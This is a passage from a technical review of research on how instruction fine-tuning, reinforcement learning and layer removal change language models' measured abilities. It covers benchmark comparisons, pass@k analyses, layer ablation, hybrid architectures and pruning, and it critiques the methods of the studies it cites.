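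Even so, the choice of grader cannot explain one large gain on MATH-500. Fine-tuning raised Llama3-3B's score from 29.0% to 67.2% under the first grader and from 33.6% to 64.2% under the second. The base model solved only about half as many problems, even with 20 varied attempts. So for small models on harder mathematics, fine-tuning did more than produce on the first attempt answers that the base model would have found within 20.

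### Altered problems and medical calculations

A model can score well on a familiar benchmark by following memorized solution patterns. Math-Perturb Hard contains 279 problems that resemble competition problems but are changed so that the usual solution fails. Munjal and colleagues found that the instruct version of Kimi-K2 scored 94.2% on MATH-500 but 76.3% on the changed problems, and the instruct version of Llama3-70B fell from 59.8% to 22.2%. The size of the drop for Qwen3-14B depended on the grader. Its score fell from 78.0% to 39.8% with one grader and from 84.4% to 68.1% with the other.

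They list no base scores for the altered problems, so these drops can't be used to judge the gain from fine-tuning. Scores for the base models may have dropped just as far, either because those models had memorized the same patterns or because the altered problems are harder.

On MedCalc, a set of about 1,000 clinical calculations, six of the eight base models outscored their instruct versions when the prompt had no examples, Llama3-70B by 6.8 points and Kimi-K2 by 6.1. Adding one worked example widened the gap for the larger models, to 19.1 points for Llama3-70B and 14.6 for Kimi-K2.

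Varied sampling may have helped the base models again. The instruct version of Kimi-K2 beat the base version by 10.7 points on laboratory calculations but trailed it by 28.3 on diagnosis. Many clinical scores are small whole numbers, which a model can easily guess by luck in 20 varied attempts.

The MedCalc figures also show signs of copying errors. Munjal and colleagues give the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B identical scores, to two decimal places, in six of seven categories. The one-example scores of the Qwen3-0.6B base model match the zero-shot scores of the Qwen3-8B base model in every category. The largest gap with a step-by-step prompt and no examples, 33.1 points for Llama3-3B, depends on one of these doubtful rows. If that row is correct, the 3B base model beat the 70B one by ten points.

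### Banning a comma

Changing the wording of a prompt can matter even when the question stays the same. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare things or explain topics such as how vaccines work, and added a sentence like "Do not use any commas in your response." They tested eight such restrictions on 40 prompts, including bans on individual punctuation marks, lists, the word "the", and connecting words such as "however".

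A language model rated a restricted and an unrestricted answer side by side for how comprehensive each was, from 1 to 10. With GPT-4o as the judge, the restrictions lowered the rating by 17% to 48% across seven instruct models. With a different judge, the smallest drop was 14%.

The models could still write full answers without the banned items. When Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct explained vaccines without "the", it wrote 55 words instead of its usual 402, but it wrote 323 when it first answered freely and then rewrote the answer under the ban. Over ten prompts and two bans, answers that had to obey the ban from the start kept 49% of the usual length for Llama, 52% for Mistral and 13% for Qwen. Rewriting raised these figures to 96%, 91% and 59%.

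Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues call this a failure of planning. Before the instruct models produced the first word of an answer, a simple statistical model could predict the answer's length from their internal vectors, explaining between 51% and 94% of the variation. Restricted and unrestricted answers also diverged within the first few tokens. Forbidding only openers such as "Certainly!" cut Qwen's average answer from 448 words to 113. Fine-tuning seems to have made long, structured answers depend on a particular way of beginning them.

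The prediction did not work at all for base models. But the researchers had only 30 base-model samples to fit it on, compared with 120 for the instruct models, so the contrast between the two is weaker than it looks.

### Did the instruct models fall further because they started higher?

The same restrictions had small, mixed effects on base models' average ratings. Llama's fell by 8% and Mistral's by 11%, while Qwen's rose by 7%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues suggest that a ban on lists can force a rambling base model to write more focused prose.

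Instruct models did start higher, and their ratings allow a rough calculation of the retained gain:

| Model | Base, free | Base, restricted | Instruct, free | Instruct, restricted | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.36 | 5.88 | 8.89 | 6.59 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 5.82 | 6.23 | 8.97 | 4.66 | −0.50 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.01 | 5.33 | 8.28 | 6.84 | 0.67 |

The instruct models' higher starting ratings do not explain these differences. Even proportionally, Llama's instruct version fell more, losing 26% of its rating compared with 8% for the base version. The base models also had room to fall further, since a rating of about 6 is well above the bottom of the scale.

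The base models may have ignored the ban, since they aren't trained to obey requests. That would explain why it didn't hurt their performance. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that two instruct models complied 94% and 96% of the time on average, but they give no compliance rates for base models.

The averages also hide cases in which both versions' ratings fell by similar amounts. Banning "the" lowered Llama's rating by 24% in the instruct version and 23% in the base version. Mistral's rating fell by 20% in the instruct version and 24% in the base version. So the claim that fine-tuning created the weakness holds much better for some restrictions than for others.

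The retained gains in the table are rough because the judge rated each answer relative to the one beside it. It compared restricted instruct answers with long, well-organized ones and restricted base answers with weaker ones, so a 6 may not mean the same in both cases. Showing the judge a restricted instruct answer beside a restricted base answer would avoid this problem.

### What the judges could measure

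The measured loss in answer quality depends heavily on the rating method. The judge found an average loss of 3.5% when it rated each of Llama's answers alone, but 23.4% when it saw two answers together. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that single ratings miss most of the loss. But the judge's instructions for the side-by-side ratings were to "be discriminating" and to reserve the lowest ratings for very brief answers, which may have exaggerated the effect of differences in length.

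Ten people with scientific training also rated pairs of answers without knowing which were restricted. Their ratings for comprehensiveness fell by 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen, close to the drops in the language models' ratings. Correctness fell less, by 6%, 11% and 22%. The drops are therefore unlikely to come simply from bias in the machine judge, although people comparing two answers side by side may also exaggerate the contrast.

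In another check, GPT-4o listed the factual claims in each unrestricted answer and found only 49.8% of them in the restricted one. Some of this loss is probably ordinary variation, because two unrestricted answers to the same question would also include different facts. With lists banned, Mistral's answers were slightly longer than its unrestricted ones but contained only 59% of the original claims.

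Fine-tuning teaches models to give thorough answers, and these measures show that this habit is easy to disrupt. The rewriting experiment shows that much of the underlying ability survives. None of the measures counts solved problems, so they don't show whether a comma ban would also reduce an instruct model's gain on GSM8K.

### Scores that rise and fall together

If fine-tuning mainly makes existing skills easier to use, instruct models should do well on the tasks where their base models do well with a good prompt. Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, tested this with Llama-2 and Mistral. They fine-tuned 90 models themselves, which let them control the training tasks. They then compared the tuned models' zero-shot scores with the base models' few-shot scores.

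The two sets of scores correlated significantly across tasks. They were especially close on six tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests that the fine-tuning data did not cover. Whenever the tuned models scored clearly above random guessing on one of these six tasks, the base models also did when given examples.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues also made the prompts harder by translating some into Scottish Gaelic and, in others, replacing informative labels such as "Premise" and "Hypothesis" with "Input 1" and "Input 2". Both kinds of model got worse, but the correlation held. They conclude that pre-training data limits what instruct models can do, and that the tasks used in fine-tuning also have some influence.

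A correlation between base and instruct scores cannot establish such a limit. Suppose a base model scores 20, 40 and 60 on three tasks and its instruct version scores 50, 70 and 90. The scores correlate perfectly, even though fine-tuning added 30 points on every task. Task difficulty alone could also produce a correlation, because an easy task is easy for almost any model. To show that an instruct model inherits its pattern of strengths and weaknesses from its base model, one would have to show that its scores correlate more strongly with that model's scores than with those of an unrelated base model.

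The failure to solve new BIG-bench tasks is more direct evidence, but it comes from only six tasks and models with at most 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning also helped most on tasks in its own training data, less on related tasks and least on unfamiliar ones. A controlled version of this experiment found the same order, but the result was not statistically significant. We would see this order if narrow training added a narrow skill, but also if training taught the model to recognize certain kinds of request.

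### Counting success over many attempts

A base model that fails at the first attempt may succeed at the fiftieth. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems in a test. If each attempt at problem *i* succeeds independently with probability *p*ᵢ, then for *N* problems

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

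In an invented example, a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem. A tuned model has a 60% chance on four fifths of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts (*k*) | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 48.0% |
| 8 | 33.7% | 79.9% |
| 32 | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| 64 | 96.2% | 80.0% |

With one attempt per problem, the tuned model solves almost ten times as many problems as the base model, but it can never solve more than 80% of them, however many attempts it gets. The base model has a small chance of solving each problem, so it overtakes the tuned model at 32 attempts.

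Which model is more capable depends on what one wants to know. A high pass@64 shows that the base model can produce correct answers, but this doesn't help a user who cannot tell the one correct answer from 63 wrong ones. For that user the gain from tuning is large, even though it is "superficial" in the sense that the base model could already produce the solutions.

### Does reinforcement learning add reasoning ability?

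In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this kind of crossover in real models. They studied reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models from 7B to 32B and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained by reinforcement learning alone. Both received the same zero-shot prompt and sampling settings, which avoids the main weakness of Munjal and colleagues' comparison.

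The trained models scored higher at small *k*, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at *k* = 128. In a separate experiment, continued training raised first-attempt success on training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 steadily fell.

With enough attempts, a model could reach a correct answer by luck. Answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have about a 64% chance of producing the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model gave at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME the numbers were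 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, too few to support much of a conclusion. The same crossover appeared in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck, but the starting models there had already been fine-tuned.

They also asked whether a base model would be likely to write the trained model's solutions. Their measure was perplexity, which is the loss per token in exponential form:

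$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{L}{T}\right)$$

*L* is the loss on a solution and *T* is its number of tokens. A perplexity of 2 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the base model gave the tokens was one half. The trained model's solutions had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the solutions the base model was most likely to write. This fits the view that training made some existing solutions more frequent, but the analysis covered only two problems.

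Reduced variety explains part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the temperature until the trained model's output was as varied as the base model's, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

By contrast, a 7B model distilled from the long written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, beat its base model at every *k* tested. Because the model learned from example responses, this result bears directly on instruction fine-tuning. With a strong enough teacher, fine-tuning can enable a model to solve problems that its base model fails to solve in many attempts. The teacher's solutions contain information from outside the model, whereas a reward can only select among the model's own attempts.

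### The replies

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2026, first released in 2025), Wen, Liu and Zheng argue that ordinary pass@k gives base models credit for correct answers reached by bad reasoning. They propose CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They also argue that reinforcement learning promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses.

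This objection is strongest for competition mathematics, where answers are short and the number of attempts is large, and weaker for the programming results. The hand-checked GSM8K solutions also suggest that guessing was rare on that benchmark, although the sample was small. The stricter measure requires grading thousands of solutions line by line, and its results are only as good as that grading.

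Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, accept much of the original finding and try to overcome the limit. They start from a property of GRPO, a widely used training method that samples a group of attempts at each problem and compares their rewards. Attempt *i* receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

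where *r*ᵢ is its reward (1 or 0), *r̄* is the group's average, σ_r is the spread of the rewards and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. For a problem that the model solves once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight contains a success less than 1% of the time.

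Their remedy adds a small amount of fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions to reinforcement learning. They sample 256 solutions to each training problem to find the problems that the model never or almost never solves. In each of three rounds, they fine-tune the model on the teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems, then continue with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five starting models and three mathematics tests, pass@256 fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning and rose by 9.8 points with the combined method.

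The first number supports Yue and colleagues' claim about reinforcement learning on its own. The second cannot refute that claim, because the new method depends on outside help. At least three of the five starting models were instruct or distilled models, although Cai and colleagues call all five base models.

The increase raises doubt about whether pass@256 marks the limit of what a base model can solve. The models were shown solutions to only about 60 problems, and many of the problems they newly solved must have been different ones. The teacher's solutions also demonstrated general habits, such as checking one's work and trying several approaches. Perhaps the models learned these habits, or perhaps they already had the means to solve the problems but rarely used them under the original prompt. If they already had the means, 256 failures show only that a solution is unlikely under one prompt,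 and the base model can solve more problems than the curve suggests.

Cai and colleagues also cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning did extend what models could solve. Yue and colleagues had left that possibility open. Their reinforcement learning experiments used training sets that were small by industry standards, with only 2,000 problems in the comparison of algorithms.

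A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Tsinghua paper: does RL really incentivize reasoning capacity* notes another limit on the finding, since many commercial reasoning models are not products of reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the commenter says the right test of the claim would compare DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 started from, with R1-Zero, the weaker version trained without the supervised part. A limit on reinforcement learning alone would not carry over to R1, whose supervised training could have supplied solutions that DeepSeek-V3 would hardly ever have found.

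## Removing whole layers from base and fine-tuned models

Layer ablation damages the network itself, unlike rewording a prompt or sampling more answers. An experimenter switches off one layer, runs a test, and restores the layer before moving on to the next. A layer is critical for an ability if removing it alone causes a large fall in the score. If a base model and its fine-tuned versions have the same critical layers, fine-tuning has probably not changed which parts of the network the ability depends on.

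### Why a zeroed layer passes its input on

Nepal and colleagues set seven matrices in a layer to zero, along with any constants added to their outputs. Four are attention matrices, of which three control what each token takes from the others and the fourth, *W*_O, writes the result back into the residual stream. The other three are the MLP matrices.

Llama and Qwen models also normalize vectors, which means rescaling them to a standard size. They do this before each part, and only to the copy that the part reads:

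$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad h'' = h' + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(h'))$$

The attention part ends with a multiplication by *W*_O. If *W*_O is zero, the attention part contributes zero for any input, so *h*′ = *h*. The MLP part ends with a multiplication by *W*_down, so if *W*_down is also zero, *h*″ = *h*′. The layer's output therefore equals its input.

Nepal and colleagues instead give the output as LayerNorm(*h*), a normalized copy of the input. That would fit an older design that normalizes the sum after each part. The equations above imply that skipping a layer leaves the vector unchanged, and Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) describe it the same way in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. The error in Nepal and colleagues' formula should not affect their scores, which depend on the weights they zeroed.

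### Eight models, each missing one layer at a time

Nepal and colleagues removed every layer in turn from eight models:

| Training | Qwen family | Llama family |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Instruction fine-tuning | Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Distillation | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
| Reinforcement learning | Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-SimpleRL-Zoo |

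According to NVIDIA's model card, the distilled Qwen model is based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B rather than Qwen-2.5-7B, the base model implied by the table. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had extra mathematical pre-training, so if the distilled model's critical layers had differed from those of Qwen-2.5-7B, either the distillation or the extra pre-training could have been the cause.

The critical layers were the same in the base and fine-tuned models. Removing layer 23 ruined the math performance of all four Qwen models, and removing the layers around it did less damage. In the Llama models, the critical layers were 15 and 18. The pattern held on GSM8K and MATH-500, at all five difficulty levels and in all seven subjects. Each GSM8K score came from 1,000 problems, so the sampling error is about 1.5 points, far too small to explain drops of 60% to 80%.

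In the instruct versions, the researchers also removed the attention and MLP parts of critical layers separately. At layer 23 in Qwen and layer 15 in Llama, removing either part lowered the score, and removing both lowered it further. At layer 18 in Llama, removing attention made little difference, while removing the MLP did as much harm as removing the whole layer, so critical layers in the same model can depend on different parts.

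### How tokens regroup near the critical layers

To explore why these layers matter, Nepal and colleagues examined how the models group tokens. They passed a text of 14 mathematics problems with solutions through each model and sorted the token vectors at every layer into clusters of similar vectors. They then compared each layer's clusters *D* with those of the first layer, *C*, using normalized mutual information:

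$$\text{NMI}(C,D) = \frac{I(C,D)}{\big(H(C)+H(D)\big)/2}$$

*H* measures how evenly the tokens are spread over the clusters, and *I* measures how much one grouping reveals about the other. Identical groupings give a value of 1 and unrelated ones give 0.

Early layers tend to group similar tokens, such as numbers. The value dropped sharply around layers 20 to 25 in Qwen and 13 to 18 in Llama, so by those layers the clusters mixed different kinds of token. Nepal and colleagues suggest that solving a problem requires this mixing, because the model has to relate numbers to operations and words.

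The critical layers lie in these ranges, but so do several non-critical layers, so a large change in grouping is not enough to identify a critical layer. The value hardly fell for a text of 20 trivia questions and answers. The researchers acknowledge that this could be because the trivia text contained fewer kinds of token, and they call the whole analysis exploratory.

### Shared weak points and the fate of the gain

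If instruction fine-tuning had built a new way of solving problems in other layers, the instruct model should depend less on layer 23 than the base model does, or more on some other layer. Nepal and colleagues found neither change. This is good evidence that fine-tuned models still solve problems with structures formed during pre-training, at least in these two families.

It is not evidence that the gain from fine-tuning is more fragile than the base model's own ability. For that, we would need the retained gain at the critical layers, and the published ranges are too wide to determine it. Suppose an instruct model scores 80 and its base model 50, and removing a critical layer lowers each by somewhere between 60% and 80%:

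| Base model's loss | Instruct model's loss | Scores after removal (base, instruct) | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 20, 32 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 80% | 10, 16 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 80% | 20, 16 | −0.13 |
| 80% | 60% | 10, 32 | 0.73 |

Nepal and colleagues plot the scores for each layer but don't list the numbers, so any of these cases could be close to the truth. They also don't say whether the falls are percentages of the original score, as assumed here, or percentage points.

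Even with exact scores, the Llama comparison would have a problem because the base model received a plain question followed by "Let's think step by step", while the instruct model received a chat prompt that asked for a boxed final answer. Munjal and colleagues found that changing the prompt format can greatly alter the measured gain. The Qwen comparison is cleaner because the base, instruct and reinforcement-learned models all received the same prompt.

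The contrast with factual recall also depends partly on how answers were graded. The grading program accepted any TriviaQA response that contained the expected text. For example, one question asks how old Jimi Hendrix was when he died, and a response containing "1927" would be marked correct because it includes "27". A mathematics solution, however, had to end in the right number. In a later abstract, Nepal and colleagues no longer say that recall has no critical layers, only that its drops are "relatively smaller".

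### Could small errors add up over a long answer?

A GSM8K solution takes several steps, and one mistake can make the final answer wrong, while a trivia answer may take only one step. This difference could produce the contrast even if no layer specializes in mathematics.

Suppose a problem takes eight steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, and the answer is right only if every step is. Then

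$$P(\text{correct}) = p^8, \qquad 0.98^8 \approx 0.85, \qquad 0.85^8 \approx 0.27$$

If removing a layer lowers the accuracy of each step from 98% to 85%, the score falls by 68% on eight-step problems and by 13% on one-step questions. These figures are within the ranges that Nepal and colleagues found for mathematics and recall, respectively.

Compounding also exaggerates the differences between layers. If removing a layer lowers step accuracy to 95%, the score is 66%, compared with 27% for the layer whose removal lowers it to 85%. A plot of the scores would show a deep dip at that layer, although step accuracy differed by only ten points.

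The retained gain would shrink too. Suppose fine-tuning raises step accuracy from 92% to 98%, which raises the score from 51% to 85%. If the damage then multiplies both step accuracies by 0.87, the scores fall to 17% and 28%. The retained gain is 0.33, even though the damage reduced step accuracy by the same proportion in both models.

But compounding can only magnify an existing loss of accuracy. A test with single-token answers shows whether removing a layer damages arithmetic even when the model doesn't have to write a long solution.

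### Arithmetic in a single token

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), who belong to the same research group as Nepal, ran such a test in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They used 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", to test the instruct versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. After each layer removal, they checked whether the model gave the right digit the highest probability and how much that digit's probability had changed.

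Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered both measures, and these were largely the same layers whose removal lowered its GSM8K score. Long answers therefore cannot fully explain the GSM8K drop. Removing a layer also damages arithmetic, and the errors compound over a long solution.

However, the test requires two operations, so it doesn't quite measure a single step. The model also can't write down the intermediate result, as it could in a GSM8K solution. Even the undamaged Llama model got only about 60% right. A removed layer might therefore have carried the result of the first operation to the second, which matters less when the model can write out its work.

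Written solutions show the same kind of error. Nepal and colleagues asked base models how many hours someone needs to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes. Without layer 23, the Qwen model correctly calculated a rate of 0.4 pages per minute, but then gave 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300 and converted 2,400 minutes into 30 hours instead of 40. Without layer 15, the Llama model calculated 20/8 as 4, multiplied 120 by 4 correctly, and then gave 480/60 as 96. Both models wrote fluent text and chose suitable operations, but got divisions wrong.

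Shrestha and colleagues give an example about chickens and eggs in which an instruct model multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. It then multiplied 364 by 7 and got 2,448, which is also wrong. A few selected examples cannot show how common each error is, but they fit the results of the single-token test.

### Brackets, repetition and summaries

Removing a critical layer can also make a model worse at programming. Shrestha and colleagues tested the three models on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks scored by running the code. When they removed layer 23 from Qwen, the number of programs with unbalanced parentheses rose sharply. In one of their examples of such errors, the model opened a square bracket and closed it with a round one, which stops the program from running.

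Layer 23 in Qwen is thus critical for more than mathematics. It may support something that arithmetic and code both need, such as keeping exact track of earlier symbols. Alternatively, it may serve several unrelated functions, or removing it may disturb the vectors that later layers depend on. Removing a whole layer cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Removing chosen weights instead of whole layers can be more selective. *Math Neurosurgery* describes a method that deletes a model's mathematical ability this way, with little harm to its general language ability.

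Some coding failures came from the answer's formatting. With certain layers removed, Mistral produced malformed markers around its code, which can make the grading program fail even if the code itself is sound. A low score is then weak evidence of poor programming skill. Similarly, the JSON format may have hidden correct answers in Munjal and colleagues' comparison.

To check whether the models had simply stopped writing sensible text, Shrestha and colleagues measured how often four-token sequences recurred within an answer and how similar the answers were to one another. Removing early or late layers often made the text more repetitive, and for layer 2 in Qwen this coincided with a sharp fall in task scores. But the text remained largely normal near the other sharp falls in Qwen and Llama.

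Conversely, fluency can fail without a matching fall in correctness. Removing layer 24 from Mistral caused a great deal of repetition but no matching fall in the scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started rambling.

Removing a layer did little harm to summaries of news articles unless it disrupted text generation in general. This may be due to the task as much as the layers, since a summary can lose a detail and still be useful, while one wrong bracket or product can make a whole program or calculation fail.

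Not every layer helps with mathematics. Shrestha and colleagues could remove some early layers of Qwen and some deeper layers of Llama with little effect. *When Less is More* (2026), a blog post, reports that removing layer 28 from Llama-3.1-8B raised its GSM8K score from 48% to 59%. Trying every layer and picking the best result will sometimes yield an improvement by chance, and a layer near the output may also affect the format of the answer. The result needs replication before we can conclude that the layer harms reasoning.

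### The same questions with different scoring

The scoring method can also affect whether a layer appears critical. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models on MMLU in three ways. Two methods compared the probabilities that a model assigned to possible answers. In the third, the model wrote its own answer.

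With the two probability methods, performance dropped much only when the earliest layers were removed. When the models had to write answers to the same questions, with the same layers removed, losing middle and later layers also caused substantial drops. Song and colleagues conclude that probability scoring underestimates the damage and that writing an answer depends on the whole network for reasoning and coherence.

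Alternatively, the damaged models may still have favoured the right option but failed to state it in a form the grader could read. In that case, probability scoring would measure their knowledge better, though written answers would still be the better test of whether someone could use the models. Marking a sample of the failed answers by hand would show how many contained the right choice.

Mathematics can also look robust under probability scoring. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, removing any one layer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by no more than 6 points on the standard measure or 8 on a related one. Song and colleagues found drops of 60 points or more when the same model had to write solutions to GSM8K problems. This comparison exaggerates the effect of scoring, because the two tests contain different problems and a multiple-choice score can't fall far if it starts near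 the guessing rate. Still, it would be hard to identify any layers critical to mathematics from the MathQA results.

This difference in scoring does not explain the contrast Nepal and colleagues found, because their models wrote answers to both the mathematics and the trivia questions. It does affect studies that compare GSM8K with multiple-choice knowledge tests and attribute the whole gap in results to reasoning.

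The critical layers were more stable when only the number of worked examples changed. In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6, 23 or 35 caused large drops on GSM8K with either one or four examples in the prompt. Layer 23 is near the end of the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-7B but only about two thirds of the way up the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, so it is not a fixed "mathematics layer" across Qwen models.

### Putting base weights into a distilled model

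Song and colleagues also compared Llama-3.1-8B with the version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Removing certain early or middle layers lowered both models' GSM8K scores by about 60 points or more. The distilled model started with a higher score and held up slightly better when deeper layers were removed. Song and colleagues conclude that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly through the network, whereas Nepal and colleagues emphasize that the critical layers stay the same.

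The two findings are compatible because a model can keep its most vulnerable layers while becoming a little less dependent on others. There is little evidence of a major redistribution, though, since the largest drops were similar in both models.

A second experiment tested the fine-tuned change more directly. In one layer of the distilled model at a time, Song and colleagues replaced the attention part's output matrix, *W*_O, with the base model's version:

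$$W_O^{\text{distilled}} \leftarrow W_O^{\text{base}}$$

Undoing distillation's changes to one matrix in a layer left the layer working and lowered the GSM8K score by at most 6 points. Removing a whole layer lowered the score ten times as much in the worst cases, which suggests that much of what makes a layer critical was already in the base model.

The replacement left the MLP part and the other attention matrices distilled, so it does not show how much the score would fall if a whole layer returned to its base weights. In Llama's instruct version, for example, nearly all the damage from removing layer 18 comes from losing the MLP part. When Song and colleagues made the replacements cumulatively, the score fell by up to 40 points after the first few layers. The gain from distillation may therefore depend on combined changes in several layers, although mixing weights from two models can also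 fail because the parts no longer work together.

Song and colleagues also removed single attention heads, the units within an attention part that each gather information from other tokens. In the last layer of Qwen3-8B, removing certain heads lowered the GSM8K score by about 60 points. In the three layers they tested in the distilled Llama model, the largest drops were 3, 1.5 and 0.8 points. They conclude that this model, too, relies on a few specialized heads, but differences of a point or so are close to sampling noise. In the layers they tested, removing any one head seems to do little harm to the distilled model's performance.

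### Models that mix attention with other mechanisms

Most of this evidence comes from transformers that use attention in every layer. Hybrid models combine attention with mechanisms that need less compute and update a running memory as they process text. Borobia and colleagues studied two small hybrids. Qwen3.5-0.8B has 18 layers that use one such mechanism, linear attention, and 6 that use ordinary attention. Falcon-H1-0.5B has 36 layers, each with an attention path and a memory path side by side, and an experimenter can switch off either path.

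Removing all the components of one kind severely damaged both models. GSM8K scores fell from 35% to zero in Qwen, whichever kind was removed, and from 40% to 3% or zero in Falcon. MMLU scores fell to about the guessing rate. This damage was too severe to show what each mechanism contributes to mathematics. Removing 18 random layers from Qwen gave an average score of 19.9% over five tests, almost the same as the 20.2% after removing the 18 linear-attention layers.

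Smaller removals in Falcon were more informative. Borobia and colleagues switched off one kind of path in the early, middle or late third of the network:

| Paths removed | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 40% |
| Attention, early third | 27.8% | 4% |
| Attention, middle third | 44.1% | 0% |
| Attention, late third | 55.3% | 26% |
| Memory, early third | 25.5% | 2% |
| Memory, middle third | 45.4% | 28% |
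| Memory, late third | 53.8% | 16% |

Without attention in the middle third, the model kept more than half of its lead over guessing on MMLU but solved none of the GSM8K problems. So mathematics can be unusually vulnerable in a hybrid model too, and not necessarily in the layers where removal does the most general damage. The GSM8K scores after removal come from only 50 problems. The zero is still clear evidence of a large loss, but differences such as 16% against 26% are uncertain. Part of the contrast between the two benchmarks may again come from the answer format, since MMLU is multiple-choice and GSM8K requires a written solution.

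The hybrid experiments also show that perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, is a poor substitute for task scores. Removing Qwen's linear-attention layers multiplied its perplexity on Wikipedia text by about 35,000, while removing its ordinary attention layers multiplied it by 82. Yet MMLU fell to near chance in both cases, at 25.0% and 21.4% respectively. *When Less is More* also reports that when single layers were removed from Llama, the damage to perplexity did not predict the damage to GSM8K.

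Borobia and colleagues suggest that hybrids may tolerate random damage better than ordinary transformers. Removing six random layers increased the average perplexity of the hybrid Qwen3.5-0.8B about 5,400-fold, compared with about 640,000-fold for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which uses ordinary attention throughout. But the hybrid's average depended almost entirely on one of five trials, which removed the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350. With so few trials, the difference between the two models could largely depend on which layers were randomly removed.

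Averaged over all five trials, removing six random layers raised perplexity 66 times as much as removing the six attention layers, which gave a perplexity of 625. The random average was higher only because of the one trial that removed the first layer. In the other four, removing random layers raised perplexity less than removing the attention layers did.

These hybrid experiments tested only base models. They show that some layers matter far more than others before instruction fine-tuning, but not whether a hybrid's critical layers stay the same afterwards. Borobia and colleagues propose testing fine-tuned versions next.

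## How much retraining restores after layers are removed

Developers who use depth pruning to make a model smaller and faster usually remove several layers at once, then try to repair the damage with recovery training.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, found that a little retraining can be enough to preserve a model's performance after layers are removed. They pruned seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion weights, then trained them on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Llama-2-70B could lose about half of its layers before its MMLU score collapsed, Mistral-7B about 35% and the Qwen models about 20%.

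This result came from MMLU and BoolQ, classification tests in which the model only has to choose among given answers. On GSM8K, where the model has to write a solution, Llama-2-70B got worse with any amount of pruning. Gromov and colleagues suggested that the deeper layers store little knowledge but matter for reasoning.

They also considered whether pruning simply harms long answers. When the pruned model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, its score again stayed fairly flat. But even the intact model scored only about 43% this way, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so the score had less room to fall. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, the score began to fall as soon as layers were removed, so the need to write an answer can't explain every loss.

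### Choosing which layers to remove

Many pruning methods remove the layers that change the residual stream least. *ShortGPT* (2024) introduced a measure of this change called Block Influence:

$$\text{BI}_i = 1 - \text{average of } \frac{h_i \cdot h_{i+1}}{\lVert h_i\rVert\,\lVert h_{i+1}\rVert}$$

Here *h*ᵢ is the vector that enters layer *i* for a given token, and *h*ᵢ₊₁ is the vector that leaves it. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, averaged over the tokens of a sample text. A layer that barely changes the vectors' direction scores close to zero and is among the first removed. *ShortGPT* used this rule to remove about 25% of the weights and kept about 90% of performance.

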